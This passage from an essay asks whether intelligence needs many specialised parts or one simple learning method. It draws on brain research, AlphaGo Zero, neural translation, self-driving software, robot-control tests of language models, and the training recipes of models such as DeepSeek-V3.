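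A more useful test is whether the face area develops in an animal that has never seen a face. In 2017 Michael Arcaro and colleagues raised monkeys without letting them see faces and found that they didn't develop the usual face areas, although other specialised areas seemed normal. The monkeys preferred to look at hands. This is evidence that face areas depend on learning, but Zador cites earlier work in which monkeys without experience of faces preferred them at first sight. Both findings could be right if a simple inherited preference, perhaps outside the cortex, normally directs a young monkey's attention to faces and the cortex then learns from what it sees.

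Modular theories also don't easily explain why the same brain regions are used in so many tasks. Kvalsund and Lepperød cite the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson, who concluded that most regions serve many functions and can't be specialised for one kind of subject. Byrnes can imagine a learner reaching quantum mechanics from principles such as "things are often composed of other things", but can't see how a collection of special-purpose mechanisms would. Both objections apply less to Hanson's general-purpose tools, because each tool serves many tasks.

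### Where the innate abilities are

Zador's argument for inherited structure is stronger because it rests on what animals can do before they have had time to learn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Some species of deer mouse dig long, complicated burrows and others dig short ones. Mice raised by foster parents of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig.

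Natural selection should favor inborn ability over learning when both lead to the same adult performance. Suppose one species performs at 98 percent of its adult level from birth, while another starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up. If they are otherwise equal, more of the first species will survive the month. Zador expects learning to evolve mainly where it eventually allows better performance, or where the world changes too fast for evolution to keep up. For example, a fruit-eating animal can inherit an interest in trees but has to learn where the good ones are.

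He concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and that clever learning algorithms explain much less of it than AI researchers tend to assume. But he also thinks that the cortex may consist of many copies of one basic circuit, with minor variations, and that this circuit may serve many different tasks. The innate part provides a scaffold for learning. Young rats, for example, start to form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, using cells that are ready to represent places, but they have to learn the particular places.

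Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a single system and doesn't consider that the cortex and the brainstem might differ completely in this respect. If the brainstem can make a newborn animal walk, then walking at birth isn't evidence against the cortex being untrained at that point. According to a 2023 review that Byrnes cites, cortical control of the eyes, face, head and limbs is absent in people at birth and develops slowly over the first year and beyond.

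Experiments on babies are hard to interpret, however. Some researchers reported that newborns stick out their tongues to imitate an adult, while others found that flashing lights and bursts of music produce the same response. A three-month-old has also been awake for about four million seconds, so it has had plenty of time to learn.

The first detailed atlas of human brain cells fits Byrnes's division well. In *Transcriptomic diversity of cell types across the adult human brain* (2023), Kimberly Siletti and colleagues measured which genes were active in more than three million cell nuclei from about a hundred places in three donors' brains. They sorted the cells into 461 clusters and 3,313 finer groups, and found great diversity among neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain. Axios reported in *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) that the brainstem and hypothalamus have many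 more types of neuron than the cortex, which surprised the researchers. In 2004 the neuroscientist Richard Masland had estimated that the cortex might contain as many as a thousand types of neuron.

This variety is also evidence for the many-tools view, because the brainstem is part of what a newborn inherits. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* gives the example of swallowing, in which a brainstem circuit has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with breathing so that food doesn't enter the lungs. Other cells in these regions produce thirst, itching, nausea or a need for company. Each job has its own inputs and timing, so, as with the payroll program, no general rule could replace the separate parts.

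A person could presumably learn physics without being able to swallow unaided, so many of these parts have little to do with general intelligence. But curiosity, an interest in faces and a wish for approval affect what a child pays attention to and practises, and therefore what the cortex learns. According to the review, the brainstem and hypothalamus produce the rewards that guide learning, and their products include curiosity and compassion. Byrnes has a similar view, so he can be right about the cortex even if a human-like learner also needs a long list of inherited drives. Nobody knows how many of those drives a generally intelligent system would need, or how long a description of them would be.

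### Why people can do so much more than chimpanzees

Yudkowsky thought that a modest improvement in brain design separated people from chimpanzees, while Hanson attributed the difference mainly to accumulated culture. The genetic difference is small. The two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, a little over 1 percent, and at several million places where one has gained or lost DNA. About half of the single-letter changes occurred on the human side. A compact list of those human changes would take about 23 megabytes, or less than 2 megabytes if only the 8 percent that might matter were included. That is enough for sixty thousand lines of code, so the small genetic difference makes a large set of new mental parts less likely but doesn't rule it out.

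Comparisons of human brains with those of other animals have mostly found more of the same tissue. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* says that the human cortex doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's over six million years because the cells that produce neurons multiplied more, without new cell types evolving. Zador sees no evidence that the human brain uses any basic principle that a mouse's lacks. He thinks the gap between a mouse and a person may be smaller than the gap between the AI of 2019 and a mouse.

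This favours a simple learner but is a problem for the idea that a better learning method made people different. The basic organisation of the neocortex is about 100 million years old, and for nearly all of that time no animal did science. If the method has barely changed, something else must have made people different, such as the size of the cortex or what it had to learn from. So far, the cell atlases have shown little sign of the architectural differences between humans and other primates that could change Hanson's mind.

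Culture explains much of what people can now do. Humans have had roughly modern brains for a few hundred thousand years, but have farmed for only about twelve thousand and done modern physics for a few centuries. Their genes changed too little in that time to explain these advances. Many apparent leaps also built on earlier steps. James C. Scott's *Against the Grain* describes how hunter-gatherers burned land to attract game and encouraged useful plants long before anyone farmed.

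But giving a chimpanzee access to human culture isn't enough. In the 1970s Herbert Terrace's team raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him about 125 signs. Terrace concluded from recordings that Nim mostly imitated his teachers and never learned to form sentences. By contrast, when deaf children in Nicaragua came together in new schools from the late 1970s, they developed a sign language with its own grammar, although no adult had one to teach them. Byrnes sees this as a sign of how much a brain's learning algorithm can do without copying. Defenders of modules have long cited the same children as evidence for an inherited language faculty.

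In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantities and cause and effect. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got about 74 percent right and the apes only about a third. If people simply had a better general learning method, one might expect the children to be ahead on both kinds of problem. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the experimenters were human and the children had already spent two years learning from people. But it suggests that an early talent for learning from others may have made cumulative culture possible.

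A talent of this kind could account for Hanson's threshold, because a species that copies accurately can keep adding to what earlier generations discovered. The change that produced it could be small and specific, perhaps a stronger tendency to watch what other people are looking at. The talent could also be a by-product of a larger cortex that learns everything better. The advantage would then appear first in social tasks because they require the most learning.

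The cultural explanation is compatible with the simple-learner view, though it is often taken as evidence against it. Both attribute the detail in human knowledge to experience. A physicist's knowledge comes from experience, much of it other people's, and does not require a long inherited program. If Hanson is right about chimpanzees, it would be harder for one AI project to get far ahead by finding a better learning method, but that method could still be short. The many-tools view would be better supported by evidence that learning from others depends on many inherited abilities, such as separate mechanisms for following a gaze, imitating an action and judging whom to trust.

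## Have single learned systems replaced software built from parts?

Engineers can throw away a working design and start again, which evolution rarely does. When they replace a program made of many hand-designed parts with one that learns, they find out whether the task needed those parts.

The best-known claim about such replacements is in *The Bitter Lesson* by Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. He sees a pattern throughout seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a field into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying. Later the program stops improving, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which puts far more computation into search and learning.

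Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. During a project of two or three years, a team's computing power hardly changes, so adding knowledge is the obvious way to get better results. But if the price of computation halves every two years, the same money buys 32 times as much after ten years and about a thousand times as much after twenty. A method that can use the extra computation will then overtake one that can't.

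His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, while others used statistical models that needed much more computation. The statistical models won, and neural networks that used even less human knowledge later improved on them.

Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and this is his reason for not writing them by hand. He takes the simple-learner view that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover such contents.

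Some of his examples are less clear-cut than he suggests. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, won mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, but it evaluated them with about 8,000 features its designers had chosen, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings.

Sutton says that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Convolution applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, so a network that learns to recognise a cat in one corner can recognise it anywhere. This design itself builds in human knowledge about images. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, objecting that people were still doing much of the design.

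Later work on vision favoured Sutton, however. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google removed most of the convolution. They cut each image into small squares and gave them to a transformer, a type of network designed for text. The new network did worse than good convolutional ones when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million. The built-in knowledge had substituted for data, and it stopped helping once there was enough data.

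### What AlphaGo Zero removed

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had several parts, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. One neural network, trained on the moves of human experts, suggested moves. Another estimated who was winning. A third, faster component used hand-designed features to play positions out to the end of the game. A tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves, combined their results.

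AlphaGo Zero uses one network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning. The network starts with random weights and trains on games the program plays against itself. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 continuations, and this search usually finds a better move than the network first suggested. Training then adjusts the network to match the moves selected by the search and to predict the winner. The improved network makes later searches stronger.

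In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. It used four of Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48.

DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and compared it with the earlier programs. The ratings below use the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three-quarters of games.

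| Program | Human games in training | Tree search | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | Yes | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master is the most informative comparison, because it used the same network design and learning algorithm as Zero but started from human games and kept the hand-designed features. Master was 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and Zero was 327 points stronger than Master. So roughly three-quarters of the improvement over Lee came without removing human knowledge, though Master and Zero may have differed in other ways, such as how long they trained. Human knowledge was unnecessary, but removing it was not the main reason the program became so strong.

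Replacing AlphaGo's separate networks for choosing moves and evaluating positions with a single network improved its play a great deal. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same games to separate the effects of the design changes. Combining the two networks raised AlphaGo's rating by about 600 points, which they attribute partly to saving computation but mainly to the network having to find features that served both purposes. Switching to a newer type of network, borrowed from image recognition, added about another 600 points.

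AlphaGo Zero still had some built-in knowledge. It had a perfect simulator of the rules, a network shaped to fit the 19-by-19 board, and the information that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. Engineers also wrote its tree search, which added more than 2,000 Elo points. Without the search, the network was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan, so AlphaGo Zero was not purely a learned system.

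DeepMind soon reduced the list further. By December 2017 it had applied nearly the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In 2019 its program MuZero matched these results without using a simulator of the rules in its search. Instead, it learned to predict the information about each move's consequences that the search required. One of Hanson's readers had said that repeated simplification of this kind would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

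After a day of training, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program with hand-written rules for judging positions. A commenter in the discussion of MIRI's essay on AlphaGo Zero raised a reasonable objection. They estimated that AlphaZero had used about 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish, and that giving Stockfish the same increase might have improved it by a similar amount. It was therefore still barely possible that the best chess program would use no neural network. Stockfish's developers settled the question in 2020, when they added a small network and the program became much stronger. They later deleted the hand-written rules, but kept a search algorithm with many chess-specific refinements.

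### What the Go result says about the debate

Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his own view and against Hanson's view of the AI industry. As he understood Hanson, adapting AI to any field should require many components from many companies, which would stop a single laboratory from getting far ahead. MIRI quotes him as saying that AlphaGo Zero was "much simpler than that", and that others lacked Google's chips or DeepMind's skill in using published ideas. He accepted that the program wasn't a general AI, but thought even narrow systems should not look like this if Hanson were right.

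Hanson saw the Go system as only one more general tool in a long series. He added that progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. That estimate now looks much too long, but his main point is a fair criticism of any argument from one board game. Go has fixed rules, no hidden information and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games without waiting for anything to happen in the real world.

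The long history behind AlphaGo seems to favour Hanson too, although a method that took many people decades to find can still be short. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) calls AlphaGo the culmination of decades of research on a surprisingly wide range of techniques. Programmers had combined search with a way of judging positions since the 1950s. Tree search with random sampling transformed computer Go in 2006, and from 2013 researchers showed that neural networks could learn video games from screen pixels.

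The amount of practice AlphaGo Zero needed is more of a problem for the simple-learner view. Another commenter estimated that someone who plays two games a day for sixty years will play about 44,000. The program needed more than a hundred times that number. Human players also learn from books, problems and teachers, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a short, simple learning program may need more data, which is easy to generate in Go but hard to get in most of life.

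### Half a million lines of translation code

Google Translate is a better test than Go because language is full of exceptions. According to Google's chief scientist (Dean, 2026), the service started in 2006 with the largest 5-gram model of its time, which predicted each word from the four before it. The system at the time split each sentence into short phrases, looked up possible translations in a table, tried them in different orders, and used the 5-gram model to choose the most fluent version. In 2016 Google began replacing this system with a neural network that took in a whole sentence and produced its translation.

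O'Reilly's *What machine learning means for software development* repeats Dean's report that 500 lines of code had replaced 500,000. The article calls lines of code "a questionable metric" but still describes a thousandfold reduction as huge.

The 500 lines used TensorFlow, Google's library for building neural networks, which is itself a large program. They also depended on special chips, according to Google Research's *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*. At launch, the network translated only from Chinese to English, which made up about 18 million translations a day but was one of more than 10,000 language pairs. The 500-line count almost certainly excludes the software that received requests and returned translations. It also excludes the network's weights and the translated sentences it learned from.

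TensorFlow contains no facts about Chinese or English, and people also use it for images and speech, so it is fair to leave it out when asking whether translation needs its own special parts. We should count it when asking how much code a learner needs in total.

The old system learned its table of phrases from existing translations rather than relying on a collection of grammar rules, so the change was from many learned parts to one. High Scalability's *Machine Learning Driven Programming*, which summarises a talk by Dean, explains that this saves so much code because a system with many complicated subsystems usually needs a lot of complicated code to join them. Google found that it could replace all of this with data and very simple algorithms. A good part of the 500,000 lines may have existed only to join the parts.

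Translating between just over a hundred languages with a separate tool for each pair would take more than 10,000 tools, counting each direction separately. In late 2016 Melvin Johnson and colleagues at Google trained one network on several pairs at once, adding only a marker at the start of each sentence to show which language to translate into. After training on Japanese and English and on Korean and English, the network could also translate between Japanese and Korean, although its training included no examples of that pair. A separate tool for Japanese and Korean would have needed training from scratch.

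Translation was one of many cases. Warden (2017), in *Deep Learning is Eating Software*, describes seeing the same process every day at Google across hundreds of projects, including an upgrade to search ranking. A team would find that a neural network could replace explicit program logic it was responsible for. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had called this new kind of programming Software 2.0. Image recognition is a leading example in O'Reilly's essay *Software 2.0*, because it once consisted mostly of features that engineers designed, with a little machine learning at the end.

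These replacements happened mainly where people could collect examples but couldn't write down the rules. For instance, nobody knows how to write explicit instructions for recognising a face. O'Reilly points out that billing is the opposite, because a few business rules are easy to program but the data to learn them from would be hard to collect. Payroll programs have therefore stayed much as they were.

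### Two ways to drive a car

Karpathy was running the AI group at Tesla when he wrote that essay. Tesla's driver-assistance software used neural networks to recognise lanes, signs and other cars, but hand-written code made many of the driving decisions. In early 2024 the company began releasing version 12 to customers. According to its release notes, a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets.

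Some of the complications moved from the code into the training data. American regulators had made Tesla stop its cars from rolling slowly through stop signs. In the old software, programmers could fix this by changing a rule. But a network that imitates drivers will learn to roll through, because hardly anyone stops completely. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2023 that the company had to find examples of the few drivers who did.

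Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has kept more separate parts. Its cars use detailed maps, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. In late 2025 Waymo described a large learned model whose components train together. But the model produces explicit descriptions of roads and other road users, and a separate layer of software checks a planned path before the car follows it.

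Faults can be easier to find in software built from separate parts. After an empty Waymo car hit a utility pole in Phoenix in 2024, the company traced the crash partly to software that had set the expected damage from hitting a pole too low. It recalled the software, corrected that value and updated its map. But separate parts don't prevent mistakes. In December 2025, Waymo announced another recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

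Waymo had a stronger safety record than Tesla in 2025. Its cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of January 2025. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo estimated that the cars had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Tesla's customers still had to supervise their cars, and in October 2025 regulators opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that some had run red lights or entered the wrong lane.

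We can't conclude from this that a modular design is safer. Tesla relied on cameras without lidar and let customers use the software almost anywhere, while Waymo chose its cities and mapped them. A supervised car and a driverless one also produce different kinds of accident data. To isolate the effect of the design, someone would have to test both kinds of software in the same cars on the same roads. It is more informative that both companies have given learned networks more of the driving, and that Waymo has still kept a separate check on the result.

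### One model for many jobs

Go programs and driving software each do one job. Language models are more relevant to general intelligence because one model does many unrelated jobs. Until the late 2010s, developers usually trained separate systems to translate, summarise, answer questions and judge whether a review was favourable. A single model can now do all of these and write software as well. Dean notes that Google Translate has started to use Gemini, Google's general model.

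After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented on Yudkowsky's post (MIRI) that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3 as of AlphaGo Zero. He wrote that each combined a simple, standard design with a great deal of computation and beat many specialised algorithms without extra training for the task, and that GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2 mainly because it was bigger. Kokotajlo acknowledged that GPT-3 didn't match the best specialised system on many tasks, but he thought it was ahead when one model had to do a whole collection of them.

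This is stronger evidence than AlphaGo Zero, because Hanson had said such demonstrations lacked breadth. He could answer that everything GPT-3 did was a form of writing. That answer is harder to apply to controlling a robot, which requires judging distances, keeping balance and using the right amount of force.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then tried the task ten times, in rooms with different layouts, lighting and details.

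OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 managed 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol 41. Astra got full marks for playing a tune on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Some other tasks were too hard for every model. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no attempt at the laundry ended with any items in the washing machine.

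Tests with real robots have also shown rapid improvement. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on a two-armed robot that attempted 16 tasks, 30 times each. The success rate rose from 19.6 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in 143 valid attempts. Williams's *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) describes a less formal demonstration, in which an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, with remarkably good results by the fifth version.

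*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, ranks general language models first and second, ahead of systems built specifically for robots. But the best language model completed only about one in ten of the hardest tasks on one set of real robots, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost $115.

It isn't clear how much of this ability is a by-product of general training. Across 21 language models, Playground found that those better at coding were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81, as one would expect if both relied on a shared ability. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points higher on the robot-control index than its coding scores predicted, and a 400-point lead on that index means ten times the odds of beating a rival. Playground suspects that companies have started training their models specifically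 for robots. If so, the learning method may have stayed general while the training data became more specialised.

### The parts underneath

When a language model controls a robot, other software often does the fast, detailed work. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested models from earlier that year with several levels of assistance. With the least assistance, a model set the forces in the joints itself. With more assistance, it gave instructions such as "walk forward" to a separate network that had already learned to coordinate the joints.

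The models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly. With a robot arm, their success rate on full kitchen tasks was between 0 and 5.5 percent. They did much better when supervising a pretrained controller, and none could control a humanoid without one. The researchers paused the simulation while a model computed its next action, so slowness doesn't explain these failures. It would be a further obstacle with a real legged robot, which needs about 83 decisions a second to stay balanced, because the models could make only one every few seconds.

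This makes the November results harder to interpret. Every model in the Artificial Analysis test walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, yet none could do the laundry. That is easier to explain if walking was largely solved before the language model gave any commands. A Stanford project made the division explicit by packaging navigation, grasping and whole-body movement as commands for GPT-6 to call, according to 雷峰网's *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」*, a Chinese trade-press report.

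The combination doesn't always beat its parts. Berman and colleagues also let language models supervise a smaller network trained to move a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. On average, the combination did worse than the network alone. Newer language models reduced performance less because they were better at detecting when an action the network proposed would fail. The best ones helped on tasks the network couldn't do alone. The general language model was most useful for choosing what to do when the specialised network had no good action to propose, much like the manager in Minsky's account of the mind.

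### The parts around the model

Language models also depend on the harness around them. A coding harness lets a model read files, run commands and see the results. Retrieval software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input, so the model can use facts missing from its weights.

Benchmarks now often measure a model and its harness together. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scores GPT-6 Astra at 67 for coding in OpenAI's harness, Codex, and Claude Fable 5.1 at 70 in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. The three-point difference could come from the models, the harnesses or how well each model fits its harness.

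A commercial harness can be large. Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code in March 2026, and press reports put it at about 512,000 lines, close to the amount Google had cut from Translate. A product needs code for displaying text, asking permission, handling errors and connecting to other programs, so we can't tell from the line count how much of the code makes the model more capable, or whether the complexity has simply moved into the harness.

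Researchers have tested this by giving the same model a rich harness and a minimal one. In 2024 John Yang and colleagues at Princeton built SWE-agent, which gave a model special commands for searching and editing code. Given reports of real software bugs, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 18 percent with SWE-agent and 11 percent with only an ordinary command line.

A year later, members of the same group released a version whose central program has about 100 lines. It sends the conversation to the model, runs the command the model proposes, adds the result to the conversation and repeats. With Claude Sonnet 4, on a different selection of bugs, this version solved about 65 percent and the full SWE-agent about 67 percent. The special commands increased the number of solved bugs by only about 3 percent with this model, compared with more than 60 percent with the older one.

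Sutton would predict this pattern, in which hand-built help loses value as the learned part improves. But two comparisons are too few to establish a general rule, and both concern fairly short coding tasks. A harness may matter more on work that lasts for days, when a model has to keep track of what it has done. Even the 100-line version relies on the operating system, the programming tools and a command line, which together contain many millions of lines of code.

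Developers have also begun to divide work among several agents, each a model working toward a goal in its own harness. In 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent planned a search and assigned parts of it to other agents working in parallel. On the company's internal test, the system did 90 percent better than a single agent. The agents were general models with different instructions, though they divided the work as modules do. Describing the team takes little more than a description of the models and a few pages of text, just as Simon's repeated blocks needed only a short description.

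Much of the advantage also came from using more computation. Anthropic's multi-agent system processed about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. On a test of finding obscure facts online, the amount of text agents processed accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in their performance.

Dividing work among agents can also make results worse. In 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. On a financial task whose parts could be done separately, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the previous one, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Simon's condition for useful modules, that the parts interact only weakly, seems to apply also to teams of AI agents.

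### When a general system writes its own parts

Language models now write and use much of the modular software that people once wrote by hand. In the humanoid test, the models saved code during practice and ran it again later. This fits both Hanson's expectation that capable systems will combine many tools and Sutton's expectation that general methods will find those tools.

A general system can benefit from using narrow programs. A language model may do hundreds of billions of calculations to produce one word. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers that way is wasteful and sometimes goes wrong, whereas a one-line program gets the exact answer almost instantly. Similarly, a company with 10,000 employees would do better to have a model write a payroll program once than to have it work out every payslip each month, and an accountant could inspect the program. For these reasons, ordinary software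 will probably remain common, however general the systems that write it become.

The dispute about the learner depends on who has to supply the parts. A part that people must design before the system can work is evidence for the many-tools view. But if a model reads a bank's documentation and writes 5,000 lines of code to handle the bank's file format, the detail came from its training and the documentation. Those lines are learned content, like an adult's skills, and nobody had to build them into the learner.

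One way to test this is to remove a part and see whether the system can build a replacement. Berman and colleagues did something similar when they gave models a training program, a graphics chip and four hours to produce their own controllers for legged robots. The better models trained controllers that got a four-legged robot to stand up fairly well, but none succeeded with a humanoid one.

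## How complicated is the recipe for a leading AI model?

The length of the program that trains a language model is the closest thing in AI to a measurement of how complicated the learner is. That program has to exist before the model can learn anything, so it doesn't count as learned content, unlike a controller that the model trains for itself.

Andrej Karpathy has spent years writing the shortest versions of this program he can. His *microgpt* (2026) is a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains a small language model and then runs it, without outside libraries. According to *The Illustrated MicroGPT*, an earlier version had 243 lines, and he shortened it by simplifying the part that traces errors back to the weights.

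### Training in 200 lines

The program learns from about 32,000 first names and then invents new ones. It takes a name such as "emma" and shows the network the letters so far. The network gives a probability to each of 27 continuations: the 26 letters and the end of the name. The error is the log loss on the letter that came next, measured in natural logarithms instead of bits. An untrained network gives every continuation a probability of about 1 in 27, an error of 3.3. After a thousand names the error is about 2.4, so the network typically gives the right letter a probability of about 1 in 11.

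To reduce the error, the program calculates how each of the network's 4,192 weights affects it. It does this by recording every addition and multiplication that led to the prediction, then working backwards through the record with the chain rule from calculus. If raising a weight by 0.001 would raise the error by 0.0005, the program lowers that weight slightly. It adjusts all the weights this way and moves on to the next name.

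The network is a small transformer. For each letter, it scores how relevant every earlier letter is, then mixes in information from those letters in proportion to their scores. This step is called attention. A large language model does the same with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeats the step through dozens of layers.

Karpathy says the file contains the whole algorithm and "everything else is just efficiency". But microgpt only predicts text. His nanochat also trains the model on conversations, rewards it for solving maths problems, and provides a web page for chatting with it. When released in October 2025, nanochat had about 8,000 lines of code and could train a weak chatbot for about $100. It also relies on PyTorch, a very large library for building neural networks. Like Google's TensorFlow, PyTorch contains no facts about any particular subject.

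The part called "just efficiency" makes a large difference to training time. Training DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. If microgpt performs ten million operations a second, it would need roughly ten billion years to do that many. The simple-learner view requires a learner that works in a realistic amount of time, so its defenders can't ignore what makes training faster. But they can reasonably ask whether the code that speeds up training has to contain any knowledge of law, chemistry or Portuguese.

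### What a laboratory adds

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models' weights, has described its recipe in unusual detail. Its December 2024 report covers V3, a network with 671 billion weights trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A report on V3.2, a year later, describes much more extensive training after that first stage. The table lists the main additions to the 200-line program and what would probably happen without each one if DeepSeek had unlimited time and memory.

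| Addition | What DeepSeek did | Probable result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed computing | Split the work among 2,048 chips and sent data between them while they calculated | Nearly the same model, after about 320 years on one chip |
| Numerical tricks | Stored most numbers in multiplications in 8 bits instead of 16 | Nearly the same model, since the error differed by less than 0.25 percent in tests |
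| Mixture of experts | Used only 8 of 256 small specialised networks per layer for each token, plus one shared by all | A similar model at a higher cost |
| Data selection | Filtered web pages and increased the share of mathematics and code | A different model, probably weaker on the tasks people care about |
| Tasks and graders | Rewarded the model for solving about 85,000 problems | A model that predicts text well but is worse at long tasks |

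The items in the first three rows mostly save money or time. They also account for much of the difficult engineering, such as scheduling thousands of chips so that few sit idle. None of this code is specific to any subject the model learns, so it makes the program longer without supporting the many-tools view.

The last two rows affect what the model can do. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The basic rule is short. A grader can check a mathematics answer against the correct one or run tests on code, but somebody has to supply the problems. Reinforcement learning took about 0.2 percent of V3's computing time. For V3.2, DeepSeek used more than a tenth as much computing on it as on the first stage.

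For V3.2, the company first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and web search. The specialists all started from the same network and learned by the same method, and only their problems and graders differed. They then produced examples for training a single general model, which went through another round of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks.

DeepSeek also tested whether practice in one area helped in others. When it trained the model on a wide variety of invented tasks, such as planning a trip within a budget, the model improved on three tests of using software tools. Training only on coding and search didn't improve those scores. So at least in this case, a general learning method produced broad ability only when the practice was broad. That supports part of Hanson's view, but people didn't have to create the variety by hand. An AI agent made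 more than 1,800 practice environments, including their tools and the programs that graded the results.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that models given hundreds of attempts at each problem solved at least as many problems before reinforcement learning as after it, although they did worse with a single attempt. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for longer, and it solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. Even if Yue's result holds more generally, a model that succeeds once in 300 attempts is of little use to someone who can't recognise the right answer.

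### How much better have the methods become?

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much less computation a new recipe needs to match an old one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on one scale of ability and estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level fell about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that cost $36 million to train would cost $1 million two years later, even if chips got no cheaper.

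To get this figure, they had to separate the effect of better recipes from that of more computation, so they estimated how much extra computation helps when the recipe stays the same. They had enough data for only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Data from two of the families implied that recipes improved four- or fivefold a year, and data from the third implied twentyfold. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

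MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to match an earlier model falls even faster, by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on the essay objected that this estimate depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Later models can match an inefficient model with much less computation, so including these two makes progress look faster.

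These totals can't show whether the progress came from one large idea or many small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how much different advances contributed, starting from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

First, they trained small transformers with one improvement removed at a time. Most improvements saved less than half the computation. The savings also overlapped. A modern transformer was measured to be 7.9 times as efficient as the older design they used for comparison, while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7.

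That older design was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, from about 8-fold at one level of error to 29-fold at a lower one. They extrapolated that the advantage would be 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, and 352-fold at those of 2023.

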